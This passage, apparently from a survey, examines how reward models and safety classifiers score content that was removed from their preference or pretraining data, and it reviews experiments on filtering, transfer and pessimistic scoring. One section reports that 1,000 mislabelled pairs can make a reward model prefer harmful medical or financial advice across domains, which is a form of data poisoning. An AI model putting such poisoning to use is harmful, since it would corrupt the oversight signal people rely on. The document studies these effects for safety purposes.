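Tang and colleagues also show that 𝒞 is no larger than the product of two coefficients, one for prompts and one for responses. If all prompts on a subject are deleted, the prompt coefficient becomes infinite when the policy is given any prompt on that subject, however close the policy stays to its starting point. Deleting a kind of response makes the response coefficient infinite if the policy ever produces a response of that kind.

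An infinite coefficient makes the bound uninformative, but the damage can still be limited. For example, a policy that writes removed content once in a million responses has an infinite coefficient, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, those responses can change its average reward by at most one millionth. One can split the bound into an ordinary part for the covered text and a second part equal to the share of removed content in the policy's output. The second part is harmless while it is small, but optimization can increase it quickly, as in the rise from 0.1% to 64%.

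Some definitions of coverage leave more room for generalization. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses one that depends on which reward models are possible. Its coefficient is large if some candidate reward model is nearly right on the training pairs but wrong about the policy's responses. In the two-feature example, the coefficient is infinite because the hazard weight w_h can take any value without affecting the fit to the training pairs. If every candidate's hazard weight had to be exactly −3 times its detail weight, learning the detail weight from harmless pairs would also determine the hazard weight. The coefficient would then be finite even though the data contained no hazardous text. Scoring removed content correctly thus depends on something other than the data tying the unknown weights to the known ones.

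Developers can improve coverage by collecting new preferences on the policy's current responses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) recommends this, arguing that the coverage coefficient of a fixed dataset "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". New data can fill accidental gaps, but a deliberate gap will remain if the developer applies the same filter to the new data.

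### Scoring pessimistically

Pessimism means scoring a response by a cautious estimate of its reward, usually a lower confidence bound, instead of the best estimate. When there is little data about a response, the range of plausible rewards is wide and the lower bound is low. Zhu and colleagues gave an early argument for using pessimism in RLHF. They constructed a problem with four possible actions where a policy that maximizes the usual reward estimate gets at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, no matter how many comparisons are used to fit the estimate. With the pessimistic estimate, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

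Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a simple form of the rule. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the pessimistic score is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

In the two-feature example, suppose the model's uncertainty about w_h is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With β at 0.2, the harmful answer's score falls from 2 to −0.5. The refusal has no hazard, so its score stays at 0.5 and is now the higher of the two.

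Pessimism is a choice about which mistakes to avoid, and probability theory alone does not require it. The same paper shows that a standard Bayesian treatment without a robustness requirement changes the minus sign to a plus, so uncertainty raises the score and the harmful answer would get 4.5.

Pessimism also penalizes good content in the removed region. For example, HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip a question from someone who feels depressed. If a careful, supportive answer to it has a detail of 2, and the reward model is as uncertain about this kind of text as it was about hazard, the answer also scores −0.5. It loses to a curt refusal at 0.5, although most people would surely prefer the supportive answer. The penalty depends only on how little data there is, so it can't separate a supportive answer from a dangerous one. In the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove, the pessimistic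 policy's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy, so the guarantee fails if the best response to a prompt is of the removed kind.

This drawback may be acceptable for content that is nearly all harmful, such as detailed instructions for making nerve agents. It is much harder to accept for medical advice, fiction or sex education, where a filter has removed good responses along with bad ones.

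The effect of pessimism on missing prompts is less clear. All the responses to a prompt share its subject, so uncertainty about the subject affects their scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Zhu and colleagues remove this shared uncertainty by subtracting a common reference point from the features before computing the penalty, which then reflects only uncertainty that differs between responses. A stock refusal closely resembles refusals elsewhere in the training data, while a specific answer to a removed question has no such close match, so pessimism would probably favor the refusal here as well.

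Pessimism also needs a measure of uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide. A common substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models and use the disagreement between their scores as the estimate. In the two-feature example, ten models that all start with w_h at 0 would keep it there, so they would score the harmful answer identically and apply no penalty. Members of real ensembles differ more than this, but Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that they can share failures, and calculate that an ensemble of five typically misjudges the variance by about 71%. Models built from the same base model on the same filtered data seem especially likely to give similar scores even when they have no relevant data to support them.

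More recent work suggests that pessimism is not always necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for policies that use the plain estimate, which takes much less computation than pessimism. But those guarantees still contain a coverage coefficient, so they are not useful where there is no data.

### What theory cannot settle

The theorems cover every reward model that fits the training data, but a developer trains one model, starting from a particular pretrained network. That network was trained on a great deal of text about hazards, including text that condemns them, and the evidence from Christian and colleagues suggests that some of a base model's leanings survive preference training. In the two-feature example, this would correspond to starting with a negative w_h. Theory does not show whether the inherited weight is closer to −3 or to −0.3.

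Real networks also lack a separate feature for each concept. Suppose the network represents hazardous text as partly rude, and preference training has made it deduct a point for that much rudeness. The harmful answer's lead over the refusal then falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and its chance of being preferred falls from 82% to 62%. If the network instead represents the harmful answer as expert writing, and training has made it add a point for expertise, the lead rises to 2.5 and the chance to 92%. In both cases the reward model applies a pattern that is correct for the remaining data to the removed region, and the result depends on which features overlap.

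The features can change too. Zhu and colleagues keep them fixed to make the mathematics tractable, but developers usually train the whole network, so even preferences about recipes or holiday plans could alter how it represents hazardous text. No existing theory predicts the direction of such changes for a real language model. To find out, researchers would have to train reward models with and without the content and compare their scores.

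## Experiments that train a reward model without one kind of content

To isolate the effect of removing content, researchers would train two reward models from the same base model, one on a complete preference dataset and the other on the same dataset with one kind of content replaced by an equal amount of other data. They would then compare how the two models score the missing content. The closest experiments all depart from this design. Several compare whole datasets that differ in more than one way, and those that delete a single topic measure refusals or classifications instead of reward scores.

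### Training on half of the preferences

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has two parts. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with everyday tasks and chose the better of two responses. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of the two. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on mixtures of the two parts, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. They had 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, so they kept every mixture at that size. Models trained entirely on either part did "significantly worse than chance" on the other.

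A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would pick the right response about half the time, and its accuracy would rarely land far from 50% by chance. On 2,000 test pairs, for example, pure guessing would score below 47% less than once in 200 attempts. Accuracy far below half therefore means that the scores separate good responses from bad ones but rank them in the wrong order, so reversing the model's choices would make it more accurate than chance.

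The reversal comes from the labels. In the helpfulness data, people usually preferred the response that did more of what the user asked. A model trained only on that data applies the same rule when a user asks for help robbing a bank, so it favors the response that people rejected. A model trained only on harmlessness data learns roughly the opposite rule, and scores refusals and evasive replies above substantive ones even when the user asks for a recipe. Poor responses in the data may have strengthened this rule. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a sample of the preferred harmlessness responses and judged that in 44.5% of them the chatbot had simply failed to give a useful answer.

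The experiment does not show whether the helpfulness-only models gave harm itself a positive weight. In the two-feature example, the harmful answer scored higher than the refusal even with a hazard weight of zero, because it was more detailed. Distinguishing the two explanations would require test pairs in which the harmful and harmless responses are equally detailed.

The reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger ones did better on both kinds of data at once and depended less on the proportions. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture included some of each kind, then stayed fairly flat. In a related test, the team made each harmlessness comparison count ten times as much in the loss. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable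 requests from harmful ones, and can therefore apply a different rule to each. A model can only learn the second rule if some of the data contains it. Larger models learned more from a small share of data (the smallest share tested, 10%, was still 4,200 comparisons), but the inversion still occurred when that share was zero.

The preference data also contained hardly any code, but this caused no such conflict. When the team took language models already trained on Python and optimized them against these reward models, the larger ones wrote slightly better code than before, though putting a couple of code examples in the prompt worked slightly better still. The experiment measured the policies' code, not the reward models' scores, but it suggests that preferences about conversation don't conflict with good programming in the way that preferences about helpfulness conflict with refusing.

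### Transfer between unrelated tasks

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested many more gaps of this sort in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training a reward model with a different target dataset for testing it. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a Meta model that is now several generations old.

Reward models often remained accurate on content that looked very different from their training data. One trained only on answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Another, trained on easy visual-reasoning puzzles, reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Python programming and US history have almost nothing in common, but in both the better answer is the correct one, and the base model had been trained on plenty of text about each.

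The researchers then wrote tests in which the answer that follows the instruction differs from the one that sounds normal. Some prompts offered the responder $100 for disobeying. Others asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or posed trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. The table shows three of these results, alongside the accuracy LLaMA-30B could reach when trained on suitable examples of the target task.

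| Source data | Target test | Accuracy after training on source | Accuracy after training on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Visual-reasoning puzzles | Trick questions | 13% | 100% |

The last column shows that the base model could make these distinctions, so inability was not the main cause of the failures. The source data did not train it to use them. The model trained on puzzles did succeed on one of the tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), scoring 94%.

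Clymer and colleagues built their benchmark from 15 varied distribution shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. They compared seven training methods, and even the best one was near or below chance on 6 of the 15. That method leaves the model's weights unchanged and finds a direction in its internal activations that separates good responses from bad. Because the team chose the shifts for their difficulty, the 6 failures are weak evidence of how often transfer fails in general, and the results are more useful for comparing methods. Ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than the best method on familiar data, 94% to 86%, but improved less on unfamiliar data, by 4% against 12%. A developer who chose between the two by testing on held-out pairs from the training distribution would have picked fine-tuning, the one that generalized less well.

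The reward models also tended to favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. The researchers compared them with a baseline that picked whichever response had the lower perplexity under LLaMA-30B without fine-tuning. The trained reward models chose the same response as this baseline on 70% of the test pairs, but chose the correct response on only 66%.

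It is not clear why. If the models had learned to use low perplexity as a shortcut, we would expect them to rely on it most when it had worked best on the source data, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers suggest instead that fine-tuning teaches the models to rely on features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak too. Under either explanation, a fluent and familiar-sounding answer to a dangerous question could score well for reasons unrelated to its quality, even if such content was removed from the training data.

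Between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, larger models transferred better across the extreme shifts but on average did no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes. A few examples from the target task often helped more than a larger model. When the researchers replaced 6 of 650 training examples with such examples, the results changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. The main exception was a shift in which the preferred response in the source data was always the shorter one. The model still favoured short responses even when the longer response was preferred in 10% of its training pairs.

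If a filter misses six examples, they might be enough to correct the reward model's scores for a whole topic. But the six in this experiment were ordinary examples of the target task, while the examples a filter misses are unrepresentative. The length result also shows that a strong enough pattern in the retained data can outweigh many more than six examples.

Smaller changes of dataset cause milder problems. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in a weak-to-strong setting, in which a small teacher model learns from the original preference labels and then labels new pairs for a larger student. This setting is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained on one dataset, tested on others meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness, and measured how many percentage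 points the student gained over its teacher.

Some gains shrank or disappeared when the students were tested on a different dataset. An 8-billion-parameter student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher's accuracy by 1.48 points on held-out pairs from the same data, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. A student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did well on that dataset, but its accuracy on Anthropic's data was 0.39 points lower than its teacher's.

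Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset shifts the model's internal representations towards the quirks of that dataset. They add a penalty for moving those representations too far from the pretrained ones, and this method came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons. With the penalty, a student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, a collection labelled by GPT-4, but trailed it by 2.61 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. HelpSteer3 leaves out sensitive content, which may explain the shortfall on Anthropic's data, but the two datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and response styles, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

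### How far a thousand pairs can reach

The labels in all of these experiments were meant to be correct. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested what happens when a small set of labels is wrong. They took two finished reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained each a little further on 1,000 pairs of responses about either medical or financial advice. In each pair, they labelled the harmful response as preferred.

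The harmful responses were plausible. In one example, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. Both responses correctly identify a febrile seizure, but one says emergency care is usually unnecessary, while the other tells the parent to have the child seen that day. The researchers matched the two responses for length and for how much they hedged. They tested the reward models on 799 pairs in eight domains. A different language model wrote these pairs so that the reward models could not simply recognize the first language model's style.

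The results for the Llama-based model, averaged over all eight domains, were as follows.

| Further training | Pairs in which the harmful response scored higher | Average lead of the sound response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 points |
| 1,000 medical pairs, both sound, politer one preferred | 9.5% | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 medical pairs, harmful one preferred | 87.6% | −2.6 points |
| 1,000 financial pairs, harmful one preferred | 97.6% | −3.6 points |

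The harmful response scored higher in 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training, across the seven domains that each model had not trained on. These domains included legal questions, home repairs, sports and computer security. The weakest transfer was from medicine to relationships, at 55%. The paired responses were similar in length and tone, so extra detail probably doesn't explain the result. The result looks like the inverted row of the two-feature table, in which the reward model gives harm itself a positive weight.

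Puri and Prakash trained models on misleading pairs after the models had already trained on about 26 million good ones, so this is not a deletion experiment. But it shows that preference data can determine scores on subjects the data doesn't cover. If a developer deletes every question about relationships, the remaining pairs on money or medicine will still change the scores for relationship advice.

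The politeness control supports a similar conclusion without any harmful labels. Both responses in each training pair gave sound medical advice, yet training on them cut the sound response's average lead over the harmful one by 92% across all eight domains. Part of this drop came from the whole range of scores shrinking. Measured in standard deviations of the leads, the average lead fell by about half, from 2.8 to 1.3. The politer responses also tended to be vaguer, and the researchers note that their harmful responses were more reassuring than the sound ones. This may be why the control model favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs. Preference data from customer service, for example, could plausibly contain the same slight preference for reassurance.

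The researchers traced the flip to the internal state at the end of the response, which the final linear layer turns into a score. In the original Llama-based model, the states for sound and harmful advice pointed in directions 27.6° apart. All the narrow training, including the politeness control, shrank this angle to about 4°. A further turn of a few degrees was then enough to make harmful advice score higher than sound advice, and only training on the harmful labels produced that turn. After 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the separation was gone but the ranking had not flipped. Whether the shrinkage is necessary for the flip remains untested.

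The effect was weaker on prompts less like requests for advice. On the safety portion of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.8% after financial training and to 85.3% after medical training, a clear loss but far from an inversion. On eight open-ended questions, the harmful response scored higher in 37% of pairs after financial training and 17% after medical training. The figure reached 90% for a question about a husband and was at most 3% for one about historical figures. The models therefore seem to have learned to favour plausible bad advice rather than every kind of harm. Puri and Prakash tested two models from one developer, ran most configurations only once, and did not train a policy on the inverted scores.

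### Deleting one topic

The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues comes closest to a deletion experiment on preference data. They removed every item from HH-RLHF whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim", "Jewish", "old" and "American". They trained three small, older language models on the full dataset, the filtered dataset, and the helpfulness part alone. They chose older models because newer ones had already received safety training.

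The models trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs. A reward is still implicit in the result. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is a constant for each prompt and so doesn't affect the ranking of responses. In words, DPO treats a response as good to the extent that training has made it more likely.

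The audit measured how often each model refused prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. It didn't measure this implicit reward.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Full | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 44.2% | 16.0% |
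| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

After the deletion, all three models became worse at refusing unsafe prompts, but two also refused fewer safe ones. The improvement on safe prompts was clearest for those that mention identity. Trained on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans but only 30% of those about young people. Training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for almost every identity term tested. Some of these terms appeared disproportionately often in the original dataset's attempts to provoke harmful replies, so the model had apparently learned to treat the terms themselves as signs of an unsafe prompt. Removing labels that create a false association can therefore improve a model's behaviour on the removed subject.

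The size of the effect is harder to trust. The filtered dataset was smaller, and the audit had no control that removed the same amount of data at random. The audit also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would count a confused reply containing one as a refusal. An implicit reward may also be less accurate than an explicit one on unfamiliar text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found the two about equally accurate on familiar data, but across five kinds of distribution shift the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst. An explicit reward model trained on the same filtered data might therefore have done somewhat better.

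The models trained only on helpfulness data refused between 0.1% and 1.4% of unsafe prompts. That fits Bai and colleagues' result but doesn't confirm it, because a model that has never learned to refuse would behave the same way as one that has learned to avoid refusing.

Safety classifiers are easier to test this way because their training items often come with topic labels. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a small classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They then picked four risk topics at random, deleted all training prompts on those topics, and trained the classifier again. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

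| Deleted topic | F1 with full training | F1 with the topics deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three of the topics barely changed. If all the copyright test prompts were unsafe, the drop in the last row means the classifier went from catching about 77% of them to about 45%. Islam and Surdeanu call 62.2 reasonable for a topic the classifier had never encountered, but a classifier that misses more than half of a category is a weak filter.

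Copyright probably differs from the others because a request for the full text of a song looks like any other request for text. It needn't involve violence, deception or hostility, so a classifier can learn little about it from the remaining unsafe prompts. Copyright is also relevant to reward models because HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip requests for word-for-word copyrighted text. Three successes out of four are weak evidence that a classifier would cope with larger deletions, since this one still trained on many other unsafe topics, including cyberattacks and hate speech, all labeled "unsafe". It also didn't have to rank responses, which is the harder part of a reward model's job.

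Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, kept much less safety data. They took a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on 500 ordinary examples and 500 examples of good responses to harmful requests. In the broad version, the harmful requests covered many subjects. In a narrow version, they all concerned harassment, and the team removed any that also touched on chemical or biological harm. A larger model wrote the responses under one of four constitutions (written sets of principles), based on consequentialism, duty, virtue, or deference to humans.

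Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses to 97.6% of test prompts about chemical and biological harm. Training on harassment alone reduced this to between 32% and 44%, depending on the constitution. Broad training reduced it to between 8% and 14%. Training on harassment therefore achieved most of the reduction that broad training did, even though the test prompts were about a very different subject, but it left about 2.3 to 5.2 times as many harmful responses under the same constitution.

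The harassment-only models were trained on the same requests under both constitutions, but on prompts about misinformation they gave harmful responses 9% of the time under the virtue constitution and 52% of the time under the deference constitution. Data on one topic can therefore generalize quite differently depending on what the preferred responses have in common.

The study trained policies to imitate good responses and involved no reward model. A policy's refusals may generalize differently from a reward model's scores. Puri and Prakash found a gap of this kind when they used DPO to train Llama as a policy on their harmful medical pairs. The share of test pairs in which the policy favoured the harmful response rose from 25% to 67%, while the reward model's share rose from zero to 88%.

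### When transfer succeeds and when it inverts

Two conditions explain most of these results. A reward model ranks responses with the removed content correctly when the base model represents that content with features that also appear in the retained data, and when the retained labels reward or penalize those features as the removed labels would have. If the retained data lacks those features, the scores depend on other differences between the responses. If the features are present but the retained labels reward what the removed labels would have penalized, the reward model ranks the worse response higher.

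The two-feature example shows how much overlap is enough for the refusal to outscore the harmful answer. Suppose a developer deletes one hazardous topic but keeps others, so that training gives the hazard weight its correct value of −3. Let s be the degree to which the base model represents the deleted topic as the same sort of hazard, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The harmful answer has a detail of 2, so it now scores 2 − 3s. The refusal scores 0.5, which is higher when s is above 0.5.

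| Overlap s | Score of the harmful answer | Chance that it beats the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 18% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 68% |
| 0 | 2 | 82% |

The results for violence and fraud are consistent with an overlap close to 1 with other unsafe topics, while the overlap for copyright seems much lower. The table also shows that a reward model that represents a topic as only slightly hazardous will still rank the harmful answer first if that answer is detailed and fluent.

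Deleting every hazardous topic leaves no examples from which a reward model could learn how much weight to give hazard. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only models were in this position. HelpSteer3-Preference comes close, because its filters and skip rules were meant to exclude all kinds of unsafe content. A reward model trained on it alone could well rank the worse response higher on plainly harmful requests. The risk is probably smaller than in 2022, since many developers now build reward models on instruction-tuned language models that already refuse such requests, and some of that training may carry over into the scores.

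The opposite inversion affects harmless questions on sensitive subjects. If a developer deletes questions about depression from a dataset made up mostly of ordinary helpful answers, the remaining preferred responses are mostly clear and considerate. A good answer about depression has the same qualities, so its score should not drop much. But if the dataset contains many refusals of requests that mention suicide or self-harm, questions about depression share vocabulary with prompts where a refusal was preferred. The reward model may then score a refusal above a supportive answer, much as GPT-2 learned to refuse innocent questions about African Americans.

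## Experiments that filter the base model's pretraining data

An overseer can still score a kind of content sensibly when the preference data lacks it, if its base model learned enough about that content in pretraining. In the two-feature example, pretraining supplied the initial hazard weight and determined how closely one hazardous topic resembled another. But developers often filter the same content out of pretraining data too. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes excluding websites known for sexual content or child sexual exploitation, then running a classifier to remove more sexual text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out explicit material and scrubbing sensitive personal information from the whole corpus. HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out both kinds of content, so a reward model that combined such a base with that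 dataset would have little relevant training at either stage. The two stages may not remove exactly the same text, since Stranisci and colleagues found that pretraining filters and safety classifiers often disagree about the same sentence.

Researchers have pretrained small models with and without one kind of text. Removing toxic language made models worse at recognizing it, while removing medical knowledge had much less effect on recognition.

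### Toxic language

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, small by current standards. To study toxicity, they scored web documents with Perspective API, a classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how likely text is to be insulting, obscene or threatening, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.3, left 61% of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and tested whether it could recognize new examples.

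Filtering out more toxic text made the models less likely to write it but also worse at recognizing it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The opposite filter, which removed the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, produced the best results on every recognition test.

Having less training data doesn't seem to explain the losses. In a related experiment on another corpus, removing the code and mathematics (19% of the data) raised average recognition by 0.2%, while removing the books (7%) lowered it by 1.3%. The books contained more profane and sexual text than the other sources. These effects are small and could partly be noise, because the team trained each model only once.

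Filtering can also weaken a model on harmless text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested several toxicity filters on the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The strictest filter kept only 22% of documents and reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt would be toxic from 87% to 41%. But reducing toxicity also worsened the model's coverage of text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. A reward model built on such a base might judge ordinary questions from or about these groups less reliably, even if its preference data included them.

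Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive discussion. The 4chan posts made up from 0% to 25% of the total, in five-point steps. The base models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose.

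Li and colleagues also used probes to examine how the models represented toxicity internally. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and its accuracy indicates how easily one can read a concept from them. The team trained a probe on each attention head (a component that combines information from different words). Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none, and more heads reached high accuracy.

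Their explanation is that networks have to represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so some concepts share directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where v_i is the direction, of length 1, that represents the concept. A value of 0 means that no other concept overlaps with it, and 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. In a toy network with only four dimensions, entanglement was highest for concepts that were rare in the training data and fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of them.

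Entanglement measures the kind of overlap that changed the harmful answer's score when the network represented hazardous text as partly rude. More pretraining data about a rare concept would probably reduce this overlap and the accidental reward or penalty it causes.

Li and colleagues then trained the models to behave better, either by supervised fine-tuning on example responses or by DPO on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The table shows how toxic the models' text was on one test, from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

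| Share of 4chan in pretraining | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Before DPO, the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the model with none, scoring 49.5 against 41.4. After DPO on the same preference data, it was much less toxic than the other model. The DPO result is the more relevant one for reward models because DPO trains an implicit reward. It suggests that the same preference pairs can teach more about toxicity to a base model that already represents the concept clearly, although the study measured generated text and not the implicit reward. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra text or from 4chan's informal style, because the researchers did not add an equal amount of harmless forum posts for comparison.

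### Medical knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They removed medicine from this pretraining data as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, because their models were too small to learn much about weapons but the larger ones could learn some medicine. They aimed to remove clinical knowledge while keeping biology.

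They compared two ways of removing the text. Document filtering deletes any page that a classifier judges to be medical. Token filtering works on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and leaves the rest of the page in place. It has two versions:

- **Masking** leaves medical tokens in the text as context, but the model doesn't train to predict them.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a marker that hides it.

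The document classifier removed 18% of pages, but only about half of the text on those pages was medical. Many of the remaining pages still contained some medical terms, since only about 23% of all pages had none.

Token removal and document filtering both removed a lot of medical knowledge. An unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest model trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine.

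The models often gave fluent but wrong answers to health questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The researchers' definition of medicine excluded psychology, so this answer may have come from psychology text that was still in the data. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model answered that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. A reward model built on one of these base models would have little medical knowledge to help it give such answers low scores.

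The filtered models could still tell medical from non-medical text. Probes trained to separate the two were only slightly less accurate on them than on unfiltered models, and the gap was smaller for larger models. To test whether this ability was useful in practice, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tried them on new questions of both kinds.

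| Filtering method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Almost as often as health questions |

The model trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions better than a model that knew some medicine. The document-filtered model did badly, perhaps because the scattered medical terms in its training data made health questions harder to distinguish from others. But its poor result depended partly on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, document filtering caused fewer refusals of ordinary questions.

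These results seem to conflict with the toxicity studies, in which filtering made recognition worse. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks differ. A model that never trained on medical tokens can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words and is toxic because of how they combine. For example, "people like you don't belong here" contains no unusual word, and whether it is abusive depends on who says it to whom. A model has to learn to recognize such abuse from examples, which a toxicity filter removes.

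If the filtered models only separate familiar from unfamiliar tokens, they should have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. The researchers tested this by training probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on the token-filtered models could tell either subject from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but they were substantially worse at telling the two subjects apart. This supports the explanation, but the test used only the smallest models (61 million parameters), and the document-filtered model did not have the same difficulty. Larger models might also do better, as they did at separating medical from non-medical text.

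### Recognizing removed text and ranking it

A reward model built on such a base model might reliably detect that a response belongs to a removed category of content but be unable to tell good responses in that category from bad ones. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained a reward model or measured how models rank responses. They measured probes, classification, refusals and generated text.

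A small change to the two-feature example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that the base model represents how detailed a response is and whether its content is unfamiliar, but has no feature for whether medical advice is correct. The score is then

$$r(x, y) = \text{detail} + a \times \text{unfamiliar}$$

where a is the weight that the reward model gives to unfamiliar content. Someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. A sound answer has a detail of 1.5, a more detailed answer that recommends a fatal dose has 2, and a refusal has 0.5. Both medical answers are unfamiliar (1), while the refusal is not (0).

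When a = 0, the scores are 1.5 for the sound answer, 2 for the fatal one and 0.5 for the refusal, so the fatal answer ranks first. When a = −2, they are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the refusal ranks first. Changing a shifts the scores of both medical answers by the same amount, so the probability that the fatal answer beats the sound one stays at 62%. The reward model can learn to score medical answers higher or lower in general, but no value of a ranks the sound answer above the fatal one.

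Real responses may contain other clues, such as advice to check the packet or call a doctor, which a reward model could have learned to recognize as cautious from other subjects. But a dangerous answer can contain the same phrases. For example, choosing between Puri and Prakash's two responses about a toddler's first seizure depended largely on medical knowledge. Their original reward models could rank such pairs correctly, but the base models had presumably not had medical content filtered from their pretraining data in this way. Reward models built on largely unfiltered base models may inherit many such judgments.

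The toxicity experiments suggest a different weakness. An overseer whose base model was trained on little toxic text might still give low scores to slurs and obvious threats, because preference data or word lists can cover those. It would be more likely to miss abuse written in ordinary words, or to mistake a quotation that condemns abuse for actual abuse.

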